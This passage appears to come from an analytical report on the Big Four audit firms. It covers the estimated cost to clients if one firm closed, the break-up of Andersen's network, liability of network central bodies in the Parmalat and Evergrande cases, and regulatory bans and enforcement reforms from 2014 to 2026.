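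All else being equal, American companies preferred each of the Big Four to a smaller firm. Ernst & Young had the greatest general appeal, while PwC's appeal grew fastest with client size. The preference for large firms may depend on national conditions. Guo, Koch and Zhu applied a similar model to joint audits in France and found that clients there preferred smaller firms, all else being equal.

An audit firm may charge more to companies that especially want to hire it. Those companies would seem not to mind high fees, when they actually had a strong preference for that firm. To avoid this mistake, Gerakos and Syverson used the fee changes that followed Andersen's collapse. They reasoned that the collapse reduced the supply of auditors without changing what companies wanted from an auditor.

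This assumption may not hold, because the Enron scandal made investors more suspicious of auditors. Companies may therefore have become more willing to pay for a trusted auditor just as Andersen disappeared. If so, the model's estimate of how sensitive clients are to fees could be wrong.

With values for all its terms, the model can be used to estimate what a company would lose if its auditor closed. Suppose a company pays Ernst & Young $1 million and values the firm 0.2 units more than its second choice. If *α* is 2, the company would stay with Ernst & Young until the fee had risen by a factor of *e*^(0.2/2), or about 1.105. It would pay up to about $105,000 extra to keep its auditor, so it loses that much if the firm closes. Economists call this a loss of consumer surplus, the gap between what buyers would pay and what they do pay.

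### What losing one more firm would cost

Gerakos and Syverson estimate that the exit of one of the Big Four would cost its American clients $1.4 billion to $1.8 billion in lost surplus. That is between an eighth and a sixth of the $11 billion that American public companies paid for audits in 2010. Facing less competition, the remaining firms could also raise total fees by $470 million to $580 million a year, or about 4 to 5 percent.

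Higher fees transfer money from clients to the surviving audit firms, which would therefore profit from their rival's punishment. By contrast, a company that loses the auditor that suited it best is worse off without anyone else gaining.

The loss depends on which firm closes. Chicago Booth Review, reporting an earlier version of the study, said that PwC's failure would hurt clients most, followed by Ernst & Young's. Ernst & Young ranked above Deloitte, despite having lower revenue, because its clients had stayed with it even when another firm would probably have charged less. The estimated rise in fees in that version was only $300 million to $500 million a year, so the estimate seems sensitive to the method.

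Making companies change auditors regularly would cost more than losing one firm, because it would affect the clients of all four. Gerakos and Syverson estimated the lost surplus at about $2.7 billion if American companies had to change every ten years, and at $4.7 billion to $5.0 billion if they had to change every four. European lawmakers accepted such a cost when they adopted their ten-year limit, presumably because they thought a new auditor would be more independent.

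The estimates for the loss of a firm probably understate the harm of a sudden closure. They cover only public companies in the United States. A multinational could also lose its auditor in other countries, and a failure in America could disrupt audits of companies listed elsewhere. The fee estimate leaves out other services, which made up about 22 percent of what clients paid their auditors in 2012. The model also omits the damage to capital markets if three firms could not do all the work and investors had to wait for audited accounts.

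The model also understates how hard it is for some companies to find a replacement auditor. It assumes that when an audit firm closes, its clients spread among the remaining firms in proportion to how likely they were to choose each one before. Suppose a bank would choose PwC with a probability of 40 percent, KPMG with 30 percent, Deloitte with 20 percent and EY with 10 percent. If PwC closes, the model raises the probabilities to 50 percent for KPMG, 33 percent for Deloitte and 17 percent for EY. In reality, consulting contracts or a shortage of banking specialists may rule out one or two of the three.

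Gerakos and Syverson defend this assumption by noting that the surviving firms' relative market shares were fairly stable after Andersen closed. But that stability is an average for the whole market, and it reflects a choice among four large firms instead of three. They also assume that every company could hire a smaller audit firm. The results were similar when they repeated the analysis using only the upper half of their sample by assets, but that half still includes many companies much smaller than the multinationals that would have the most trouble finding a new auditor.

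James Peterson, a former Andersen partner, estimated from the large firms' 2011 results that a lawsuit costing $2.2 billion could break up one of their global networks. His figure for the Americas alone was $675 million. Deloitte had faced a $7 billion claim over its audits of Taylor, Bean & Whitaker, a failed mortgage lender, and settled for an undisclosed amount.

Gerakos and Syverson think that fear of further concentration has probably influenced prosecutors. Besides KPMG, they mention Ernst & Young's work for Lehman Brothers, the investment bank that failed in 2008. A bankruptcy examiner reported that Ernst & Young had helped Lehman carry out transactions that temporarily made the bank look less indebted. New York's attorney general sued Ernst & Young, but the Justice Department did not bring criminal charges.

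Their estimate gives prosecutors a rough dollar figure for one consequence of closing a firm. The $1.4 billion to $1.8 billion in lost surplus is less than the $2.5 billion in tax that KPMG's shelters cost the government. But clients would also pay higher fees every year until a new competitor replaced the closed firm, and none has yet replaced Andersen.

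## How separate national firms limit the spread of damage

Closing one of the Big Four in the United States would not automatically close it anywhere else. Its national firms are legally separate, so one does not normally have to pay another's fines or debts. Regulators in several countries have punished one national firm while the rest of its network carried on. But legal separation did not save Arthur Andersen's network, whose foreign firms left for rivals within months of the American indictment.

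### One name, many firms

Deloitte's structure is unusually well documented because investors sued over it. *In re Parmalat Securities Litigation* (Kaplan, 2009) describes its central body in the early 2000s as Deloitte Touche Tohmatsu, a Swiss association with headquarters in New York. The association set the rules, and its members were the national firms that did the audits. Each firm was a separate business under its own country's law, generally owned by local partners.

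Contracts held the network together. Each member firm signed a licence agreement and promised to follow the central body's quality standards. The central body prescribed audit methods and software, and required a review of each member's compliance every three years. Members had to accept clients referred by other members and buy set amounts of insurance, and they could not sue one another. Members did not agree to share liability, and Deloitte stressed on its website that the central body and its members were legally separate.

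Andersen had a similar arrangement. Each national firm signed an agreement with Andersen Worldwide, a Swiss entity that looked after the brand and coordinated the network, according to the European Commission's *Case No COMP/M.2810* (2002).

Ascher names heavy government regulation and massive lawsuits as the large networks' major weaknesses, and separate national firms help with both. Countries license their own auditors, and some, including Britain, require qualified auditors to control audit firms. A single worldwide company would have trouble meeting every country's rules, but local partners who already hold the licences can own the local firm.

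Evergrande, a Chinese property developer, agreed in its contracts with PwC's local firms not to bring claims against other PwC entities over its audits, according to *The first shot across the bow* (Risby, Kwok and Wong, 2026). The obvious purpose of such a clause, which licensing rules do not explain, is to keep a lawsuit in one country from reaching partners' money in another.

### How Andersen's network broke up

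In March 2002 American prosecutors charged only Andersen's American partnership, which had 28,000 of the network's roughly 85,000 people. About two-thirds of Andersen's staff worked for partnerships outside the United States that prosecutors did not charge. There were 83 of these, according to CNN/Money (2002).

Rivals wanted Andersen's foreign firms without the American one. Ernst & Young abandoned talks about merging with the whole network on 13 March, and the next day it made an offer that excluded the United States. Andersen chose to negotiate with KPMG instead. The two planned to combine all their firms outside the United States, which would have created a group with 140,000 staff and revenue of more than $12.2 billion, according to The Irish Times' *Accountancy giants ditch merger plans*.

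Andersen's national firms began joining rivals without waiting for the proposed merger with KPMG. Within days, the firms in Hong Kong and China agreed to join PwC, over Andersen Worldwide's objections, and the Russian firm chose Ernst & Young. The Australian and New Zealand firms also went to Ernst & Young. CNN/Money's *Andersen-KPMG merger talks off* (2002) reported that the Spanish firm signed with Deloitte on 2 April and that Andersen and KPMG called off their merger the same day.

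KPMG may also have feared American lawsuits. The Lawyer's *Standalone firms desert international network; Tite & Lewis now in the frame* said KPMG gave up the worldwide deal because it could not easily protect itself from claims against Andersen's partners around the world. If so, the legal separation between Andersen's firms was too uncertain to reassure a buyer.

The remaining firms then made their own deals. Ernst & Young reached agreements in France, Switzerland, Argentina and the Baltic states, and Deloitte in Belgium and Canada, according to International Tax Review's *Andersen carve-up continues in Europe and Latin America*. In Britain, Deloitte bought some of Andersen's assets and offered positions to about 260 partners and 3,500 employees.

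### Why firms that had done nothing wrong still left

The foreign firms shared Andersen's name, so a Spanish company that had hired Andersen partly to reassure investors now had the same auditor's name on its accounts as Enron. The European Commission concluded from Andersen's break-up that one member's failure to meet professional standards endangers the whole network.

The national firms also shared clients. A significant part of the British firm's international audit work came from British companies with shares quoted in the United States, and the British firm relied on the American firm's standing with the SEC to do that work. If the American firm lost its right to audit, the British firm would lose those clients, however good its own audits were. National firms depended on one another for referrals and for audits of foreign subsidiaries, so each departure made the network less useful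 to the remaining firms and gave them more reason to leave.

A rival could take over the whole of an Andersen national practice, which let partners keep their clients and colleagues. Separation made this easier. The Spanish partners, for example, could approve a merger by themselves, which an office of a single worldwide company could not have done. The national firms' independence protected many of Andersen's partners and employees, but it also helped to destroy the network.

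Companies outside the United States lost a choice of auditor as a result. The European Commission decided that Andersen's British firm could no longer compete for large companies on its own. A mid-tier firm could have built a fifth large network only by taking over most of Andersen's national firms, but by then those firms had joined rivals or were about to. The Commission could not rule out that a market of four firms would allow them to coordinate tacitly. It still approved Deloitte's deal with Andersen's British firm on 1 July 2002, because it thought the fall from five firms to four was inevitable.

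### Cases in which the damage stayed local

In later cases, the rest of the network survived. When Japan suspended ChuoAoyama in 2006, PwC set up a second Japanese firm, Aarata, and kept some of its most valuable clients there. Italian authorities indicted Deloitte's Italian firm after the dairy company Parmalat collapsed in 2003, and Deloitte remained one of the Big Four. In April 2026, Hong Kong's audit regulator fined PwC's Hong Kong firm HK$300 million and restricted its practice for six months (AFRC, 2026). That penalty, like China's earlier ban on PwC's mainland firm, applied to one member of the network.

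The Italian case shows that a criminal charge against a member firm does not have to spread to the rest of the network. Andersen was probably different because the charge hit its American firm, which had a third of the network's staff and the right to audit companies listed in New York. A multinational can keep PwC as its main auditor and hire another firm for its Japanese subsidiary, but a company whose main listing is in New York cannot keep the network as its main auditor if the American firm closes.

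These few cases do not show how a Big Four network would cope with losing its American firm. The 2005 charge against KPMG's American firm concerned tax, and the settlement did not restrict its audit practice.

### Parmalat and the central bodies

Investors have tried to hold the central bodies liable for local firms' audits, as they did over Parmalat, which understated its debt by nearly $10 billion. Grant Thornton's Italian firm audited Parmalat until 1999, when Italian law required the company to change auditors and Deloitte's Italian firm took over. According to the investors, Parmalat and Grant Thornton's Italian firm moved the false transactions to a Caribbean company that Grant Thornton would continue to audit.

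The investors sued Deloitte's and Grant Thornton's central bodies in New York. Under New York law, an organisation can be liable for another acting as its agent only if it has some control over the agent. Courts had already dismissed claims against KPMG's and PwC's central bodies, finding that common standards and compliance reviews were not enough to show control. But in 2008 a Florida appeals court had found that similar evidence about BDO's central body should go to trial.

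The investors had stronger evidence against Deloitte. In 2002 Deloitte's Brazilian firm wanted its audit report to draw attention to some of Parmalat's dealings with related companies, but the Italian firm disagreed. The Italian firm asked Deloitte's central body to "arbitrate". The central body's chief executive appointed a colleague, Richard Murray, who announced that leaving the dealings out was unacceptable. Deloitte argued that Murray had only helped the two firms reach a voluntary agreement. Judge Kaplan ruled in January 2009 that a jury could reasonably disbelieve this and find that the central body controlled its member firms.

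The investors also relied on a securities law that makes an organisation liable for those it has the power to direct, unless it acted in good faith. Deloitte pointed out that Murray had insisted on disclosure, and that the central body had checked how Parmalat reported a similar transaction in Argentina. Kaplan thought a jury might find this inadequate, because there was no evidence that the central body had asked the Italian firm whether Parmalat was pressing it to stay silent.

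A month later he also refused to dismiss the claims against Grant Thornton's central body, according to Compliance Week. Neither case reached a jury. In November 2009 Deloitte's central body agreed to pay $8.5 million and Grant Thornton's agreed to pay $6.5 million (Stempel 2009, *Ex-Parmalat Auditors Settle U.S. Investor Lawsuit for $15 Million*). The total was about 11 percent of the $138.2 million the investors believed they had lost, although their lawyer said earlier settlements might have reduced that claim.

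The Italian firm had agreed in 2007 to pay much more, $149 million, to Parmalat itself, according to Accountancy Age's *Deloitte settles with Parmalat over investor claims*. The Italian firm therefore bore most of the cost, and the settlements did not resolve whether a central body is responsible for its members' audits.

### The Evergrande claim against PwC International

A much larger case is now before the Hong Kong courts. Evergrande defaulted in 2021, and in March 2024 its liquidators, who recover money for its creditors, sued PwC's Hong Kong and mainland Chinese firms. They later added PricewaterhouseCoopers International, the network's central body. The liquidators had recovered only about $255 million against debts of $44.6 billion, according to Claims Journal's *PwC International Can’t Exit Evergrande Case, HK Court Rules* (2026), so they had good reason to sue beyond the local firms.

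The liquidators want about 57.9 billion yuan ($8.5 billion) from the two local firms. They say PwC International shares liability for 38.1 billion yuan ($5.6 billion) of this, for the audits of 2018 to 2020. They sued PwC International too late to claim for the 2017 audit.

PwC International is a British company that did not audit Evergrande, earned nothing from the audits and had no licence to audit in Hong Kong. But Evergrande's liquidators say that it could replace the leaders of member firms and that it organised 159 days of reviews of the Evergrande audits (李, 2026, *香港高院驳回普华永道国际剔除诉讼申请，需继续应诉恒大清盘人巨额索赔*). They argue that it therefore owed Evergrande a duty to supervise the local firms with reasonable care.

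On 26 August 2026 Deputy High Court Judge Patrick Fung refused to dismiss the Evergrande liquidators' claim against PwC International before trial. At this stage he had to assume that the liquidators' factual claims were true, and he decided only that PwC International arguably owed Evergrande a duty of care. The Standard's *Hong Kong court says Evergrande liquidators can pursue claim from PwC International* overstates the ruling by reporting that the court said PwC International did owe this duty. The judge also left for trial whether Evergrande's promise not to sue other PwC entities protects PwC International. PwC International disagreed with the decision and said it was considering its legal options.

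Even if the liquidators win, they may struggle to collect. PwC International is a company limited by guarantee, whose members normally promise only a small fixed sum if it fails. A judgment of $5.6 billion might therefore yield little beyond the central body's insurance and savings, unless the national firms chose to pay to protect the PwC name. The claim is also more than two and a half times the $2.2 billion that James Peterson estimated could break up a global network, though the networks have grown since then.

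### Should the whole network pay?

Suppose a national firm with $300 million in capital and insurance loses a lawsuit for $1 billion. If the firms in its network are separate, the investors recover at most $300 million, and the firms in other countries can keep auditing. If the firms share liability, the investors may recover the full amount, but partners everywhere have a reason to leave before they have to pay. A regulator that wants to punish one country's firm without losing the network should therefore prefer separation. Separation is also fairer to partners abroad who had no part in the audit.

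One objection to treating member firms as separate is that the networks sell themselves as single organisations. Deloitte's chief executive wanted clients to get "consistent seamless service across national boundaries", and member firms used the shared name to look like one international organisation. When Deloitte bought Andersen's British business, the European Commission treated Deloitte's whole network as one economic entity, citing its central management, shared insurance and system of referring clients. That decision was made under merger law, so a court applying the law on damages can still treat the firms as separate when investors sue. But all the members benefit from the shared name, while an investor who trusts it may be able to claim only against a single local firm.

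Separation can also weaken supervision. In the Parmalat and Evergrande cases, the claimants used the central body's quality controls as evidence that it was responsible. Risby and colleagues warn that well-intentioned oversight increasingly exposes networks to such claims. A central body might therefore review its members less to avoid lawsuits, which would make bad audits more likely. Regulators could reduce this danger by requiring central bodies to review their members and making them liable only for carelessness in those reviews.

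Separation between national firms probably helps a regulator punish a smaller one, but it is much less likely to contain the damage if the American firm closes. It also does not preserve companies' choice of auditor in the punished firm's own country, as large Japanese companies found when Misuzu closed.

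## Bans and lost contracts, 2014–2026

Since 2014 regulators have ordered bans or suspensions against Big Four member firms in China, India and Germany. None of the firms closed as a result, though PwC's mainland Chinese firm lost many of its largest clients. Customers have also penalised firms, most severely in Australia, where the federal government stopped giving new work first to PwC and then to KPMG.

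### Four firms at once: China, 2014–2015

In 2012 the SEC brought a case against the Big Four's Chinese member firms for refusing to hand over their working papers, the records of evidence behind an audit. The SEC wanted the papers for fraud investigations into nine Chinese companies with shares traded in the United States. American law requires foreign auditors of such companies to supply their working papers. The firms replied that Chinese secrecy law forbade them to do so and that their partners could go to prison.

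In January 2014 Cameron Elliot, an SEC administrative law judge, barred all four firms from practising before the commission for six months. The order would have stopped them from signing audit opinions for US-listed companies. Elliot had little sympathy for their dilemma, because they had taken on these clients knowing that the two countries' laws might conflict.

The firms appealed, so the bar never took effect. If it had, the firms' clients could not have moved to another large firm, because the order covered all four. American multinationals with big Chinese subsidiaries would also have struggled, because their main auditors relied on the same firms for work in China.

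The SEC settled in February 2015. Each firm paid $500,000 and admitted that it had not produced the papers before the case began. By then China's securities regulator had started passing papers to the SEC, so the commission was getting much of what it had wanted. For the next four years the SEC could also bar a single firm from some audit work for six months if that firm failed to cooperate. This threat was milder than Elliot's order but more credible, because the other three firms could have taken over the work.

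### A ban that a tribunal overturned: India, 2018–2019

PwC's Indian audit firms, known as Price Waterhouse, audited Satyam Computer Services for years without discovering that more than $1 billion of its reported cash did not exist. Satyam's chairman confessed in January 2009. In January 2018, India's securities regulator barred the firms from auditing listed companies for two years. It also ordered them and two former partners to give up about 130 million rupees (roughly $2 million) in fees, plus interest.

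The regulator let the firms finish their audits for the financial year ending in March 2018, which gave clients several months to find a replacement. An appeals tribunal then allowed the firms to keep serving existing clients while it heard their case. Price Waterhouse therefore avoided the sudden loss of clients that Andersen suffered. Any later loss of clients is hard to attribute to the ban, because a new Indian law required many companies to change auditors anyway.

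In September 2019, four months before the ban was due to end, the tribunal overturned it but upheld the repayment of fees. It held that only the accountants' professional institute could discipline auditors for careless work, and that the securities regulator had not proved that the firms took part in the fraud. Nearly two years of uncertainty was the main punishment for Price Waterhouse, which remained one of India's large audit firms.

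### A ban on new clients: Germany, 2023

EY's German firm audited Wirecard, a payments company that collapsed in June 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion supposedly held in Asian bank accounts probably did not exist. In April 2023 Germany's audit regulator fined the firm €500,000 for breaches of professional duty in the audits of 2016 to 2018. The regulator also fined five individual auditors and barred the firm for two years from taking on listed companies, banks and insurers as new audit clients.

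Commerzbank and the state-owned bank KfW had dropped EY after Wirecard's collapse, long before the ban. In spring 2023, EY announced that it would cut about 40 partners and 380 other jobs in Germany, though consulting firms were cutting staff for other reasons at the time. The firm survived, but it still faced legal risk after the regulator's case ended. Wirecard's insolvency administrator sued it for €1.5 billion.

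A ban on new clients hurts more in Europe than it did when the SEC imposed one on Ernst & Young in 2004, because European law now makes companies change auditors. If every client has to leave after ten years and a firm's contracts began at evenly spaced dates, the firm loses a tenth of its clients each year, and a two-year ban shrinks its client list by about a fifth. Without compulsory changes, a firm that lost 1.2 percent of its clients a year would shrink by only 2.4 percent over the same period. A ban also limits the choices of companies that have to leave other auditors. A German company that had to replace KPMG during EY's ban there could choose only Deloitte or PwC among the large firms.

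### Two suspensions in China, 2023–2024

In March 2023 China's finance ministry suspended Deloitte's Beijing office for three months and fined it 211.9 million yuan (about $31 million). The ministry said Deloitte had not adequately examined the assets of Huarong, a state-owned company that buys bad debts. Deloitte's other Chinese offices stayed open, so clients could remain with the firm, and they did not leave in large numbers as ChuoAoyama's clients had in 2006.

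PwC's mainland firm suffered much more over Evergrande. Chinese regulators found that the property developer's main subsidiary had inflated its revenue by 564 billion yuan (about $80 billion) in 2019 and 2020, and that PwC had in effect condoned the fraud. In September 2024 they suspended the firm for six months, closed its Guangzhou office and took 441 million yuan ($62 million) in fines and confiscated income. The total was less than 6 percent of the firm's revenue in 2022, when it was the largest audit firm in China.

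PwC's clients started leaving months before the ban, as the investigation became public. Dozens left, including Bank of China, which switched to EY. PwC cut jobs, dismissed several partners and replaced its head in China. The firm could resume work in March 2025, but it had lost much of its most valuable business.

The early departures made the suspension less disruptive for clients, most of whom had a new auditor before the busy season for annual accounts. PwC was also losing business before it knew its penalty. The departures do not show how much harm the six-month suspension alone did, because investors' distrust after Evergrande would have driven some clients away anyway.

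### A permanent ban on a small firm: BF Borgers, 2024

BF Borgers, a small firm in Colorado, audited hundreds of listed companies. On 3 May 2024 the SEC accused it of a fraud that affected more than 1,500 filings. The SEC said the firm's staff had copied old working papers, changed the dates and recorded planning meetings that never took place. The firm agreed to pay $12 million, and its owner, Benjamin Borgers, $2 million. The SEC immediately and permanently suspended both from practising before it.

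Every listed client of BF Borgers had to find a new auditor at once. SEC staff told them that they could not include the firm's opinion in any new annual report, and that a new auditor would have to re-audit any earlier years the report included. A company that needed more time could use only the ordinary extensions, 15 days for an annual report and five for a quarterly one. In 2002, by contrast, the SEC had let Andersen's clients file unaudited accounts first and audited ones later.

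BF Borgers' best-known client, Trump Media & Technology Group, hired Semple, Marchal & Cooper, a small Arizona firm, within days. Other clients went to many different small audit firms, and some filed late. The re-audits were expensive for companies with little money, and audit firms had reason to be wary of clients whose earlier accounts nobody had properly checked. BF Borgers' clients were mostly very small, and dozens of firms could do such work, so a shortage of qualified firms did not stop the SEC from acting.

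BF Borgers paid $12 million, 24 times what each of the Big Four's Chinese firms had paid in 2015. The difference does not prove that the SEC favours large firms, because inventing audits is worse than refusing to hand over papers that a foreign government wants kept secret, and BF Borgers had almost no genuine audit practice to preserve. The case shows that the SEC will close an auditor with hundreds of listed clients when other firms can replace it.

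### Australia's government as a customer

A government that buys services from an audit firm can punish it without using regulatory power. PwC Australia advised the Treasury on new rules against tax avoidance by multinationals, and leaked the confidential plans so that it could win work from the companies the rules targeted. Emails about the leak became public in May 2023, and the firm's chief executive stepped down.

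PwC Australia agreed not to bid for new federal work until 30 June 2025, a date the government later moved to 15 July, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Australia Extends Ban On PwC Contracts, Continues Ethical Review* (2025). The firm sold its government consulting business to a private-equity fund for one Australian dollar, and the staff moved with it. PwC remained one of Australia's four large audit firms. The government could be strict because it had many other consultants to choose from and because listed companies did not lose an auditor.

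On 24 March 2026 Senator Deb O'Neill told parliament about a whistleblower's allegations against KPMG Australia. According to an Australian Department of Finance briefing, the allegations included misuse of confidential information, dishonesty in tenders and failures of audit independence. Two senior leaders resigned on 29 May, and the chairman apologised "unreservedly" to the whistleblower and affected clients, as Business News Australia's *KPMG Australia hit with independent Commonwealth review amid whistleblower allegations* reported.

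KPMG then agreed not to seek new federal contracts from 16 June to 30 September. The terms, set out in the Australian Department of Finance's *Procurement of goods and services from KPMG*, resemble a regulator's ban on new clients. KPMG also could not take new work as another firm's subcontractor. It could continue and extend its existing contracts, and departments could keep using its software. The government later extended the pause to 31 October so that its reviewer, Ian Watt, could take account of other inquiries, according to its *Update on Procurement of Goods and Services from KPMG*. Western Australia agreed a similar pause. Victoria went further, and KPMG withdrew from tenders already under way there, according to Accounting Times' *A serious matter*.

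Private clients left as well. Lendlease, a property company and long-time client, said in June that it would replace KPMG as its auditor, according to Reuters. Macquarie dropped the firm in August, according to Choudhury's *KPMG 'disappointed' by Macquarie's decision to drop firm* (2026). KPMG also cut 387 jobs that month. The headline of Cueto's *KPMG Australia cuts 387 jobs as scandal collapses consulting revenue* (2026) attributes the fall in consulting revenue to the scandal, but that revenue had fallen by nearly a third over three years, so the decline began well before the allegations. The professional body's tribunal meanwhile cancelled the practising certificates of two former KPMG partners, according to Santhebennur's *Former KPMG partners given period practising ban* (2026).

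The government published Watt's review in October, and KPMG Australia (2026) responded. It is too early to tell whether the firm will win back the work it lost. PwC's pause lasted more than two years, and a firm barred from bidding for that long may lose its government specialists even if the ban ends.

### Why Australia can hardly punish an audit firm

The scandals exposed a gap in Australian law, which the Australian Treasury's *Regulation of accounting, auditing and consulting firms in Australia* (2026) describes. Most large Australian audit firms are partnerships, and a general partnership has no legal existence apart from its partners. If an audit breaks the auditing standards, only the partner in charge faces a criminal penalty, of up to two years in prison and up to A$87,360 in fines. The managers who decided how many staff to assign, or how to pay the partners, face no penalty under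 these rules.

The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), the corporate regulator, can ask a disciplinary board to suspend or deregister an individual auditor. It did so over an auditor's conduct only 17 times in the 14 years to mid-2025. An accused auditor can give up registration, which ends the board's power over the case, and then keep doing audit work under a registered colleague.

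The Treasury proposes licensing the firms themselves, which would let ASIC add conditions to a firm's licence, suspend it or revoke it. The Treasury also suggests civil penalties for firms with annual revenue of at least A$1 billion. The maximum would be the largest of A$18.2 million, three times the benefit from the misconduct, or 10 percent of revenue, with the last capped at A$910 million. A firm with revenue of A$2 billion could face a penalty of A$200 million, more than 2,000 times the largest fine now available against its lead auditor.

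Such a penalty would give ASIC a strong option short of closing a firm. Suspension would remain hard to use, because the Big Four audited about 96 percent of Australia's 200 largest listed entities in 2022. The Treasury acknowledges that suspending or revoking a licence could leave clients unable to get an audit in the short term. It also warns that partners of a deregistered firm might reopen under another name.

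Elsewhere the Treasury takes a more relaxed view, saying that the audit sector is systemically important but individual firms are not, because their people could work for other firms if theirs closed. Michael Power made a similar argument about the Big Four. The argument is convincing if people have several years to move, but a company with accounts due in three months needs auditors who already work as a team, know its business and have no conflict of interest.

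### A smaller partner cap and a possible break-up

An Australian accounting partnership can have up to 1,000 partners. The Treasury asks whether a lower limit would help partners watch one another and make a firm's failure less damaging. It offers the 400-partner limit for law firms as a guide. Chen and Murdoch reported that limit as the proposed cap.

A cap of 400 partners would not necessarily create more auditors for large companies. Audit brought in an average of 20 percent of the four firms' Australian revenue in 2025. If the same share of partners worked in audit, a firm with 1,000 partners would have about 200 audit partners. It could meet the cap by moving its consultants into a separate business, without splitting its audit practice. The market would still have four large audit firms. A cap low enough to split the audit practices might create more competitors, but smaller firms told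 the Treasury they were unsure whether the resulting practices could still audit the largest companies.

The Treasury sets out several ways to separate auditing from consulting:

- Companies could no longer buy other services from their own auditor.
- Each firm could give its audit practice a separate board, chief executive and accounts, as the large British firms have agreed to do.
- Listed companies and other large entities could hire only firms that sell no other services.

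The break-up proposal that attracted most attention would separate audit from consulting. It could give companies more auditors to choose from, because consulting contracts would no longer rule firms out, though it would not add a fifth large firm. Regulators could then suspend one firm with less risk of leaving its clients without an auditor. But audit-only firms would lose easy access to tax and valuation specialists and would depend more on a few large clients. That dependence could make them less willing to challenge those clients' accounts.

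The Treasury also proposes requiring companies to hold tenders every ten years and change audit firms after 20, the same periods as in Britain. Australian companies do not currently have to hold tenders, and one of the 200 largest had kept its auditor for 58 years.

After publication the government moved cautiously. ASIC began reviewing how the Big Four handle complaints about their audits (Umesh, 2026, *ASIC probes 'Big Four' audit companies amid misconduct claims*). In mid-July the government told ASIC to tighten its oversight but did not say how, and it kept breaking up the firms as an option (Umesh, 2026, *Australia plans tougher measures for Big Four accounting firms*). All four firms had recently embarrassed themselves in Australia. EY, for example, dismissed two employees who had allegedly obtained the prime minister's bank details. A government that wanted to replace a disgraced firm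 would therefore have had trouble finding a trusted one among the four.

The consultation closed on 12 August. Deloitte Australia (2026) supported the Treasury's general aim, and BDO, a mid-tier firm, backed "proportionate increased regulation". In September, lawmakers called for an audit shake-up after hearings on KPMG, according to Accounting Today's *KPMG scandal fires up Australian lawmakers to demand audit shakeup* (2026). The government had not approved any of the Treasury's options when they were published, and the firms' general support for better regulation does not commit them to a break-up.

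### Britain's new enforcement procedure, 2026

Britain has looked for options between a private warning and a full investigation. The FRC's old procedure offered only those two responses to a bad audit (ACCA, *FRC revised audit enforcement procedure*). Mid-tier firms in particular criticised this approach as all or nothing (Higgins, *The FRC's revised Audit Enforcement Procedure*, 2026). The FRC published a new procedure on 17 June 2026, which took effect on 1 July (FRC, 2026).

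| Route | What happens | Possible sanction? |
|---|---|---|
| Constructive engagement | The FRC and the firm agree improvements in private | No |
| Published constructive engagement | The firm makes improvements and the FRC publishes the outcome | No |
| Accelerated procedure | The FRC decides the case on evidence it already has | Yes |
| Investigation | The FRC gathers evidence and decides whether the firm broke the rules | Yes |

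Firms can also admit breaches early. In the accelerated procedure, the FRC's chief enforcement lawyer checks that the evidence is sufficient, then tries to settle. If the talks fail, the lawyer decides whether the firm is liable. The FRC will not normally announce these cases when they begin, according to RPC's *The new 2026 FRC audit enforcement procedure*.

PwC's Chinese firm began to lose clients before anyone had established what it did wrong. Keeping a new case quiet may protect a firm from this, but a company could then appoint an auditor without knowing that the FRC was close to penalising that auditor. Publishing an outcome can also hurt a firm, even without a sanction. Deloitte's American firm lost business after the PCAOB's public order of 2007, although the fine was only $1 million.

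The reform makes small and medium penalties easier to use, but it doesn't make a large firm easier to replace. Whether to ban such a firm therefore remains the FRC's hardest decision.

### When a ban holds

The table compares the orders that would have stopped a firm from doing at least some audits.

| Order | Firms covered | Could existing audits continue? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, 2014 | All of the Big Four | No, for companies listed in the US | Never took effect |
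| India, 2018 | One | Yes, at first | Overturned |
| Germany, 2023 | One | Yes | New clients barred, and the firm survived |
| Deloitte Beijing, 2023 | One office | Yes, through other offices | Suspended for three months |
| PwC China, 2024 | One | No | Suspended for six months, with heavy losses |
| BF Borgers, 2024 | One small firm | No | Permanently barred |

A regulator has a better chance of carrying out a ban if it covers one firm in one country, because clients can still turn to the firm's rivals and the rest of its network. The SEC's order against four firms would have left their clients with no practical alternative. The Chinese finance ministry limited its first penalty to a single office.

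Advance warning of a ban helps clients more than it helps the firm. Bank of China had time to replace PwC before the suspension, while BF Borgers' clients had no time to find a new auditor and some filed late. But clients who expect a ban may all leave before it starts, so a six-month penalty can damage the firm for years. A regulator can limit this by letting the firm finish the current year's audits, as India did, or by barring only new clients, as Germany did.

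Rivals must also be free of conflicts before they can take over the audit, and a large company may need time to end its consulting contracts with them. The Australian Treasury wants companies to start tenders early enough for bidders to give up conflicting work, and clients of a suspended firm would need the same notice. BF Borgers' clients rarely had this problem, because most were too small to buy much consulting and could choose among dozens of auditors.

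India's ban met most of these conditions but failed because the regulator lacked the legal power to impose it. This weakness is more serious in Australia, where audit partnerships hold no licence that ASIC could take away.

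## Plans for the failure of a large audit firm, 2005–2026

In late September 2005, a month after the KPMG settlement, William McDonough, the outgoing chairman of the PCAOB, admitted that American regulators did not know how they would cope if one of the Big Four failed. "None of us has a clue what to do," he said, according to *PCAOB voices concern on 'big four' collapse*. He thought the failure of KPMG, the smallest of the four, would be catastrophic. In 2003 he had told the firms that their survival was not his responsibility, but without a plan for a closure, regulators had a strong reason to avoid causing one.

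American and British authorities have since considered how to keep audits going after a large firm fails. Britain nearly put a plan into law, but the government dropped the bill in January 2026.

### How a failure would unfold

An audit firm can decline slowly or suddenly. According to the Competition and Markets Authority's *Statutory audit services market study* (2019), a firm whose reputation is slipping would lose clients mainly when their audits came up for tender, giving the firm time to recover. A scandal, a ruinous lawsuit or the loss of a licence could instead make clients break their contracts and staff leave at once. The trouble could start in Britain or at a major firm abroad.

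Suppose KPMG's British firm collapsed in early January. Many of its listed clients would have closed their books on 31 December and normally have until the end of April to publish audited accounts. KPMG's staff would have spent the autumn testing those companies' controls, but a new auditor would have to gather its own evidence before signing. If the firm collapsed in May instead, most of these companies would have just published their accounts and have almost a year to prepare the next ones.

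KPMG audited 25 of the FTSE 100 companies in May 2026, and the other three large firms audited 72 between them. If KPMG failed, taking on all 25 would give the other three about a third more FTSE 100 clients in the busiest months of their year.

Some of KPMG's clients might find that none of the three remaining firms could accept them. Jim Peterson, the former Andersen partner, and William Kring have argued that a very large bank probably has business ties to all of the Big Four. If its auditor collapsed, the independence rules could therefore bar the other three from replacing it, as Gonzalez reported for Going Concern. This may exaggerate the problem, because a careful bank can keep one firm free of other work. But a bank that had not done so could not solve the problem in January by cancelling a contract, because its new auditor would usually need to have been independent during the year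 just ended. The regulator would have to waive the rules or let the bank publish its accounts late.

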